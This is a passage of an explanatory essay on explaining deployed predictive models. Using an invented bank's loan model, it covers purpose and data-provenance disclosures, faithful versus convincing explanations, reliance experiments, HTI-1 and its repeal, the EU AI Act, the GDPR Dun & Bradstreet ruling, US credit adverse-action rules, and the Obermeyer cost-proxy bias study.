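# Explaining deployed predictive models: what users must be told, and whether it helps them

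## What does it mean to explain a deployed predictive model?

A predictive model is a program that has learned from past cases to estimate an unknown fact or a future outcome for a new case. Doctors use such models to find the most likely diagnosis, judges to estimate how dangerous a defendant would be on bail, and lenders to estimate who will fail to repay. A model counts as deployed once people act on its estimates in real cases. Explaining it means telling people what the model is for, what data its developer built it from, and how its inputs lead to its outputs. Researchers call the study of such explanations explainable AI, or XAI.

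The example from here on is an invented bank that makes personal loans. Its model uses four facts about an applicant: yearly income, existing debt as a share of that income, late payments in the past two years, and years in the present job. The model estimates the chance that the applicant will default, which the bank defines as falling at least 90 days behind within two years. The developer fitted the model to 40,000 loans that the bank made between 2015 and 2019. One applicant has two late payments, and the model estimates her chance of default at 20 per cent. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 15 per cent unless the loan officer sees a reason to overrule the model.

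### Where the demand came from

Some of the earliest demands for explanations came from lending. Americans wanted far more credit in the second half of the twentieth century, and vetting every application by hand took too long, according to Marketplace's *the history of credit score algorithms*. Credit bureaus began to computerise their files in the 1960s and 70s. Their machines had little memory, so the bureaus kept what they could count, such as how many credit cards a person had, and dropped vaguer information, such as how responsible a borrower seemed. A refused applicant might hear only that she did not meet the lender's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of a 1976 change to US credit law, which argues for telling her the actual reason, such as a recent change of job.

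Simple scoring formulas were fairly easy to explain. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes an early medical example, the 1970s diagnostic program MYCIN, which had a substantial explanation component. In the 2010s developers turned to deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which often predict very well but which nobody can follow step by step. The label XAI, short for explainable AI, dates from that decade, and Martens and colleagues trace it to a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Legal duties to explain models have since multiplied.

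Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. A bank that buys its model from a vendor may face both problems, and no explanation technique can remove the secrecy.

### Three things a user can be told

Whether a model is "explainable" depends on what someone wants to understand. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, reviewed competing definitions and settled on one in which a system is explainable in some aspect, to some addressee, in some context, if an explainer can give that addressee information that lets her understand that aspect. Their list of aspects includes the system's intention, the relation between its inputs and outputs, and its accuracy. The list has no separate entry for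 training data, but Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, include training data among the things a transparent system discloses.

Purpose, data provenance and the relation of inputs to outputs answer different questions, and knowing one does not let the officer work out another.

- **Purpose.** May the branch also use the estimate to set the interest rate? The same data and the same arithmetic could serve either use, so only a statement of what the bank built the model for, and what it ruled out, settles the matter.
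- **Data provenance** (where the training data came from, whom and what period they cover, and how someone labelled and altered them). Were there self-employed people among the 40,000 borrowers? The model returns a percentage for a self-employed applicant either way. The loans also cover only people whom the bank accepted, so the model had no outcomes to learn from for those it turned away.
- **Inputs and outputs.** Would this applicant's estimate drop below 15 per cent if she paid off her car loan? A description of the purpose and the data, however thorough, leaves that open.

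How a model's inputs relate to its outputs is a fact about the program, but readers easily mistake it for a fact about the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The answers can differ. As Lipton notes, a borrower can improve her debt ratio, an input to FICO's scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. This improves her score without changing her ability to repay.

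### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Four parties matter most. The developer builds the model and wants to find its faults. The deploying organisation, here the bank, must decide whether the model is fit for its loans and answer for it to regulators. The overseer, here the loan officer, can accept or reject the model's output and needs to know whether to believe this particular 20 per cent. The affected person, here the applicant, wants to know why the bank refused her so that she can contest the refusal or do better next time.

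Real organisations blur these roles. Tomsett and colleagues work through a loan application and find that the staff who deal with applicants may only pass on a result, because senior employees have already set the rule that turns a score into a decision. An explanation can't help such an employee catch an error, because she has no power to act on one. The officer in the invented bank does have that power, which is important for the rest of the argument.

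The parties' interests also conflict. A loan applicant wants to know exactly what would have got her approved, but the lender worries that she will game the model. Martens and colleagues add that a sentence such as "with an income above $3,000 you would have been approved" reveals the bank's cut-off. Giving more detail does not solve the problem either. In another of their examples, a credit officer who receives a list of the 20 most important inputs does not understand the numbers and starts to ignore a model that would have improved his lending.

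*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2019) reports interviews with people at organisations that use explanation techniques. Data scientists and machine-learning engineers were the main people using explanations of single predictions, mostly to audit models before release. Few organisations showed these explanations to end users. The interviews are seven years old, and newer legal duties may have changed who sees explanations, but most of the common techniques were developed as debugging tools for specialists.

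### Global and local, built in and added on

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all cases. For the bank's model, it might be that late payments affect the estimate more than anything else, and that years in the job stop mattering after the third. A local explanation gives the reason for the model's output in one case, for example that this applicant's estimate is high mainly because of her two late payments. The officer then has a good reason to overrule the model if she finds that the late payments belong to someone else with the same name.

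Some end users seem to need global explanations, although Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a guide for safety-critical systems, assigns those mainly to developers and local explanations to end users. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. They lack a global fact about the model, and a list of the inputs that raised one defendant's score would be a poor way to learn it.

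Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation. Lipton's strictest test is whether someone could work through every step from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. Size matters more here than the type of model, so a linear formula with thousands of terms fails the test, while a compact neural network could come closer to passing. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Often it is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output.

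Rudin wants interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user does not know which ones. She also disputes that simpler models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts like the bank's. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They cite the attention weights inside language-processing networks, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on them.

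### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, and convincing if it sounds right to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a different lender's model ignores employment, but the applicant is told that "employment stability" counted against her, a case close to one that Martens and colleagues use. The reason is false, but the officer and the applicant might both accept it because lenders do care about steady jobs.

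An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data sets she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first uses race as an input.

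Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. The two researchers describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlighting describes nothing that the model did. A useful explanation may therefore be unfaithful, and whether a faithful one is useful must be tested separately. Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to asking for a yes or no.

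A true explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank truthfully tells a woman that she would have been approved if she had earned more, had been in her job longer and had asked for a smaller loan. The bank doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, points out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice. Overreliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. The goal is for users to tell right outputs from wrong ones and act accordingly.

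When a model returns a probability, a single outcome usually can't show that the model was wrong. For example, one repaid loan does not refute a 20 per cent chance of default. Experiments can avoid this problem by using a recommendation instead of a percentage, and by using cases whose outcomes the researchers already know.

Suppose the bank tests its officers this way on 100 old applications, and the model's recommendation to lend or refuse is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, the officers accept 70 per cent of the right recommendations (56 cases) and reject 40 per cent of the wrong ones (8 cases), which makes 64 good decisions. If adding explanations only makes them accept all recommendations, right or wrong, ten percentage points more often, they accept 64 of the right ones and reject 6 of the wrong ones. Good decisions rise from 64 to 70 because the officers agree more often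 with a model that is usually right. They are no better at spotting errors, and the number they miss rises from 12 to 14.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found something similar in an experiment on advice from an AI system that draws on several kinds of input. Participants followed correct advice in 74.6 per cent of cases with written explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They overrode incorrect advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall performance improved with explanations, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

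A method that explains a model's outputs also explains the mistaken ones, in the same format and tone. A bank's applicant is given "two late payments" as the reason for its decision whether or not the payments are hers. People also tend to accept long, plausible written explanations without checking their accuracy or logic, according to earlier research that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises.

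Explanations do not always raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), scores on a trust questionnaire rose whether the explanation came as rules, pictures or text. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) found no gain in self-reported trust in any condition, and an explanation lowered trust in their most accurate classifier. Neither questionnaire result shows whether people caught more errors.

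To catch one, the reader needs something to check the explanation against. Lipton retells the case of a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and so fewer of them died. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the estimate would know at once not to rely on it to send such patients home, because she already knows what asthma does to someone with pneumonia.

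## Who is required to explain a model, and what must they say?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that requires everyone who deploys a predictive model to explain it. Instead, separate rules on health records, credit and personal data impose duties to explain, and from late 2027 the EU will add a duty for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The rules differ most in who receives the explanation. In the United States, a software supplier must describe a sepsis model to the clinicians who use it, but the same rule doesn't require it to tell the patient anything. Under US credit law, an applicant who is refused must be given the lender's reasons, but the lender doesn't have to explain the model to its own loan officer.

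### Predictive tools in US health records

The longest list of required disclosures applies to hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but healthcare providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians used certified products.

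ONC's 2024 rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools inside this software, such as an alert for sepsis or a score for readmission risk. Since 1 January 2025, suppliers have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each tool, according to *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI). DIHI had earlier designed a one-page label for its own sepsis model, which HTI-1 cited several times. People often call the full set of attributes a model card, after the short documents that some developers publish voluntarily. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, suppliers must disclose this information even for another company's model if they have offered their customers the means to use it.

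The regulation sorts the 31 attributes into nine groups.

| Group | Number | What the supplier must state |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, what value it returns, and whether that value is a prediction, a recommendation or something else |
| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs a clinician's decision or replaces it |
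| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, settings and patients to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Whom the training data include and exclude, whether the model uses inputs such as race, age or social circumstances, and how well the data represent the intended patients and setting |
| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, how, where, and on which patients |
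| Measured performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the original source and from elsewhere, and any studies of the effect on patients |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often someone checks validity and fairness, and the results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

For some of these items, including external validation and results on local data, a supplier that has no information may mark the item as unavailable. A card can therefore be legally complete and still lack the facts a hospital would most want.

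The attributes cover purpose and data provenance thoroughly, but include little about how inputs lead to outputs. The supplier must disclose whether the model uses certain sensitive inputs, but not how much weight they carry, and does not have to explain individual scores. If a clinician sees a high sepsis score for a child, she may learn from the card that the developer built the tool for adults, which is a good reason to distrust the score. But if the patient is an adult in the intended population, she can't tell from the card whether the score is correct.

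ONC (2023) chose the attributes partly because existing reporting guidelines already included them, and partly because it wanted information that would expose bias and show whether a model would work outside the place where it was built. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), suppliers had to write the descriptions in plain language but could show them on the screen, behind a further click or through a link, so the descriptions did not have to appear beside the alert. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet published just before the duty began, ONC urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

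### The repeal of the health record duties

Within about a year, on 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes. Its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, does so. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, so as of 4 December suppliers must still provide all 31 attributes. HTI-5 also ends suppliers' duties to analyse and reduce the risks of each predictive tool and to let users see and edit the attributes. ONC kept these cuts to model transparency but gave up many of its other plans after public comment. It removed 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had wanted to remove, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

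In the executive summary of its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC justifies deregulation in general by arguing that fewer requirements should leave developers more time for what providers need and make it easier for new firms to enter the market. National Law Review reports that, for the model cards in particular, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC also held that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that the proposal had also cited the White House's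 policy of deregulating AI.

The evidence about use of the cards is weak because it comes from the companies that bore their cost, and because the duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it. The developers may still be right, since a clinician mid-shift has little reason to follow a link to a description of training data. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP 2026) reported in its comments that ONC had cited "a lack of evidence of utility", which is weaker than citing evidence that the cards were useless.

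Figures showing that clinicians rarely open the cards also leave out other readers, who may matter more. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that the cards mainly serve a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams decide whether to switch a tool on, and can later compare its performance with what the supplier promised. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports.

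The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. He argued that they show whether a system could reach biased or incorrect conclusions, for example by indicating which patients its training data reflect. Knowing where a model is likely to fail gives a hospital grounds for not buying it or for restricting its use, even if clinicians read nothing during a consultation.

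Other regulators cover less of this matter than ONC argues. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review. One reason is a 2016 statute that exempts certain decision-support software if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The nondiscrimination rule does apply, but it puts the duty on care providers, and in 2024 ONC itself presented the source attributes as information that would help clinicians comply. After 28 December, hospitals will still have that duty but will no longer have a guaranteed source of the information.

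A hospital can still ask for the same 31 items in its purchase contract, and HTI-5 does not stop a supplier from keeping its model cards. A large hospital group probably has the bargaining power to insist on them, but a small rural hospital may not. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. According to Legal 500, ONC expects developers to invest the savings rather than lower their prices. The agency may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

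### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so the invented bank's model would count if the bank operated in the EU. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Three articles deal with explanation, each for a different recipient.

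Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. They must include information about training data only "when appropriate", and a description of any features that help to explain the output only "where applicable". A provider whose model has no such features could argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to make the output interpretable.

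**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly with any available interpretation tools, and disregard or reverse the output when they see fit. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job. The loan staff described by Tomsett and colleagues, who only pass on a result that others have settled, would not meet that standard.

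Of the provisions discussed here, Article 14 most closely links explaining a model to catching its errors, but it includes no test of whether overseers catch them. A bank could train its officers to recognise automation bias and show them the main inputs behind each estimate without ever measuring how many wrong recommendations they accept. Officers who know about the bias may still fail to resist it, and experiments are needed to show whether explanations help.

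**Article 86** gives a person the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that relies on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The bank's applicant could therefore learn that the model's estimate put her over the 15 per cent limit, and that the officer saw no reason to overrule it. The article does not mention training data, and it does not clearly entitle her to an explanation of how the model calculated its estimate.

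None of these duties binds the bank on 4 December 2026. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. It is less clear whether the amendment also delays Article 86, which is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. The more natural reading is therefore that nobody can use the right before December 2027, though a court could disagree.

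Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, and to mark or disclose certain artificial content, including deepfakes. Most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. Its title also refers to transparency, so it is easy to confuse with the duties to explain a model. However, a notice that a customer is chatting with a machine does not explain how any model assessed her application.

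### Personal data and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives Europeans a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask any organisation that uses her data whether it makes automated decisions about her. If it does, she can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for her.

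The right clearly covers decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may also apply when a bank's loan officer makes the final decision. The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the officers in the invented bank nearly always follow the 15 per cent limit, the bank could fall under the rule. If they often overrule the model, the applicant would have a weaker claim under the GDPR and would have to wait for Article 86 of the AI Act to apply.

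Lawyers disagreed for years about what "meaningful information" meant. The Court ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The agency resisted, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and the dispute went through several Austrian authorities and courts before one of them referred it to the Court.

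The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank, for example, could tell its applicant that with no late payments her estimate would have been 11 per cent, below the limit.

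The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful, so a merely convincing reason would not satisfy the Court. But the applicant is badly placed to judge whether an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued of users in general. The ruling also leaves the organisation free to choose its method, and different methods for relating inputs to outputs can give conflicting results.

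The Court held that an organisation that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access as a general rule where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that a member state can't settle the question in advance.

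The right does not extend to the overseer, and the ruling does not address purpose or data provenance in the sense used here. Other parts of Article 15 entitle the applicant to learn why the bank processes her data and what data it holds about her, but she has no right to know whose past loans were used to train the model.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Regulation B expressly makes it insufficient to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score.

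The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it odd. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

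For scoring systems, the commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons, and the choice of method can change which reason comes first. Suppose the bank turns its model into a scorecard on which more points mean a safer borrower, and the applicant gets 10 points for her payment record and 25 for her level of debt. One accepted method compares her with applicants who only just passed. If they average 30 and 27 points, she falls short by 20 on payments and 2 on debt, so late payments are the main reason. Another accepted method compares her with all applicants. If they average 36 and 54, she falls short by 26 on payments and 29 on debt, so debt is the main reason. The notice can list both reasons when the model has only four inputs, but with two hundred inputs, the comparison group could determine which four reasons the notice gives her.

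Lenders that use complicated models are not exempt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator for Regulation B, stated in a May 2022 circular that a lender breaks the law if its model is too opaque for it to identify its specific reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, the Bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on its sample form when that item did not reflect the true reason. Circulars are a less secure basis than the regulation. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025 and announced that it would issue less guidance, so a lender should check the standing of any circular before relying on it. The duty doesn't depend on the circulars, because the statute and Regulation B require specific reasons whatever technology the lender uses.

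The notice gives the applicant a short local explanation, without describing the model's purpose or training data. It is partly meant to correct mistakes. When Congress extended the duty in 1976, the Senate committee argued in its report that a statement of reasons gives the applicant a chance to correct the error if the lender acted on wrong information. If the lender used a credit report, she can also get a free copy and dispute its contents under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

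### Who is supposed to catch the error?

American credit law and the GDPR rely on the affected person to check for errors. This makes some sense, because a loan applicant knows whether two late payments on her record are hers, while the loan officer may not. But she knows only the facts about herself. If those are right and the model still overestimates her risk, "late payments" will look like a fair reason to her. She also has no reason to complain when the model errs in her favour, so nobody reports the loans that the bank should have refused.

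The health record rules and Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act inform professionals instead. Of these, Article 14 relies most directly on the idea that an overseer who understands an output can tell when it is wrong. The American exemption for reviewable medical software rests on a similar idea, since it reduces regulation when a clinician can examine the basis of a recommendation. HTI-1 relies less on this idea, because a hospital committee can use a card to reject a tool without anyone spotting a mistake in an individual case.

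| Regime | Who owes what to whom | Parts covered | In force on 4 December 2026? | Assumes that an explanation lets an overseer detect errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes | Software supplier owes clinical users 31 facts about each predictive tool | Purpose and data provenance; very little on inputs and outputs | Yes, until 28 December 2026 | Partly: a card can show that a patient falls outside the tool's scope |
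| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider owes deployer instructions for use | Purpose; the other two only where appropriate or applicable | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, indirectly: it supplies what Article 14 needs |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider must design the system so that overseers can interpret and override it | Mainly inputs and outputs, and the system's limits | No; same dates as Article 13 | Yes, though it warns of automation bias |
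| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer owes affected person the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Inputs and outputs, in outline | Probably not before 2 December 2027 | No: it serves the affected person |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers must disclose that AI is in use or has produced certain content | None | Mostly yes, since 2 August 2026 | No |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation owes affected person the logic it actually applied to her data | Inputs and outputs | Yes | No: it helps the affected person contest the decision |
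| US credit law | Lender owes refused applicant the specific principal reasons | Inputs and outputs, for one case | Yes | No: it expects the applicant to spot wrong information |

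## What should users be told about a model's purpose and its data?

A usable statement of a model's purpose specifies which decision the model supports, who should use it and for which applicants, which uses the developer has ruled out, and exactly what outcome the model predicts. A loan officer who reads only that the bank's model "assesses credit risk" can't tell when to use it. The bank could instead write that the model helps loan officers decide whether to make a personal loan to a salaried applicant, that nobody should use it for mortgages or to set interest rates, and that it estimates the chance that the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

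Developers have to list the uses they have ruled out, because the model will return a number for those too. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggests naming the related settings where people might be tempted to try a model, and pointing them to a better tool if there is one. In one of its examples, a developer restricts a classifier to black-and-white images and directs users to a different classifier for colour images.

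*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a misuse of a predictive model in medicine. Researchers used the INFLUENCE tool to guide decisions about patients' primary therapy, although its developers had built it to estimate the risk over time that a cancer would return or spread. A doctor can't tell from that risk alone how much a particular treatment would reduce it.

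### A model that predicted cost instead of need

Developers often can't measure what users care about, so they train the model on a measurable substitute. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed how much the choice of substitute can matter. They studied a commercial model that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The model's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted how much a patient's care would cost.

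The researchers could see the model's inputs, its scores and the outcome its developer had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely can. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The model scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not use race. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

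Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

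However, the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so anyone who had checked the model only against cost, the outcome it was meant to predict, would have found little wrong. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to reaching care and lower trust in the health system.

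To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. However, the chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for only 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total-cost model's group.

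The doctors who made the enrolment decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have given 26.9 per cent. The study did not test whether doctors would have done better if told that the score stood for cost.

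The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they had the model predict a combination of health and cost instead. This cut the measured bias by 84 per cent without changing the model's inputs or training method.

Disclosing the predicted outcome would not by itself have exposed the bias. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, and a hospital would also have needed to know that American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, although researchers had known this for at least two decades. But a hospital that believes it has bought a predictor of need has no reason to compare cost with need. A local explanation might not have prompted the comparison either. If it correctly attributed a patient's low score to low spending in the previous year, a doctor could easily take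 the low spending as a sign of good health.

### What a provenance record contains

A record of where a model's data came from helps users foresee where the model is likely to fail before it makes any predictions for them.

| Item | What to record | Failure that a user can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whose records the developer used | Another organisation records the same fact differently, and the model misreads it |
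| Period | When the cases began and when their outcomes became known | Conditions have changed since, so the estimates are now too high or too low |
| Population | Whom the data cover, and where | The model is less accurate for people unlike them |
| Missing groups | Who is absent, and why | The model gives these people estimates that nobody has checked |
| Labelling | Who or what settled the outcome of each past case, and by what rule | The model learns the mistakes in those outcomes |
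| Cleaning | Which records the developer dropped, and how it filled gaps | The model treats a guess as a fact, or has never seen certain kinds of case |
| Training and test data | Which cases the developer used to fit the model, which to test it, and how it divided them | The published accuracy is better than users will get |

Labelling errors are hard to spot because the test data usually contain them too. Suppose the bank let borrowers pause their payments in 2020 and recorded them all as up to date. Some people who would otherwise have defaulted then count as good borrowers. The model learns to give people like them low estimates of default risk, and its test results look fine because the test loans contain the same mistake.

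Cleaning the data can do similar damage. If the credit bureau has no file on some borrowers, the developer may enter zero late payments for them. The model then receives the same late-payment count for a person who has paid on time for ten years and one who arrived in the country last month. A faithful local explanation would give "no late payments" as a reason for both low estimates. The officer would need the provenance record to learn that the newcomer's zero means "unknown".

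The last row matters because developers test models on cases they kept out of the fitting, and how they choose those cases affects the result. If the bank picks its test loans at random from the same years as its training loans, it learns how well the model predicts other loans from those years. Fitting on loans from 2015 to 2018 and testing on loans from 2019 would give a better idea of how well the model predicts later loans, though still not of how well it will do in 2026. This information is of little use to the officer assessing an applicant, but more useful to the staff who decide whether the bank should keep using the model.

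### Model cards, datasheets and TRIPOD+AI

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record to accompany a trained model. Its nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended use, relevant groups and conditions, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. They most emphasize reporting results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were White secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men in factory jobs.

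The template is weaker on where training data come from. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to describe the data, and in that case they ask for a minimum of detail, such as how various groups are distributed in the data. They also say that the section on model details should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques.

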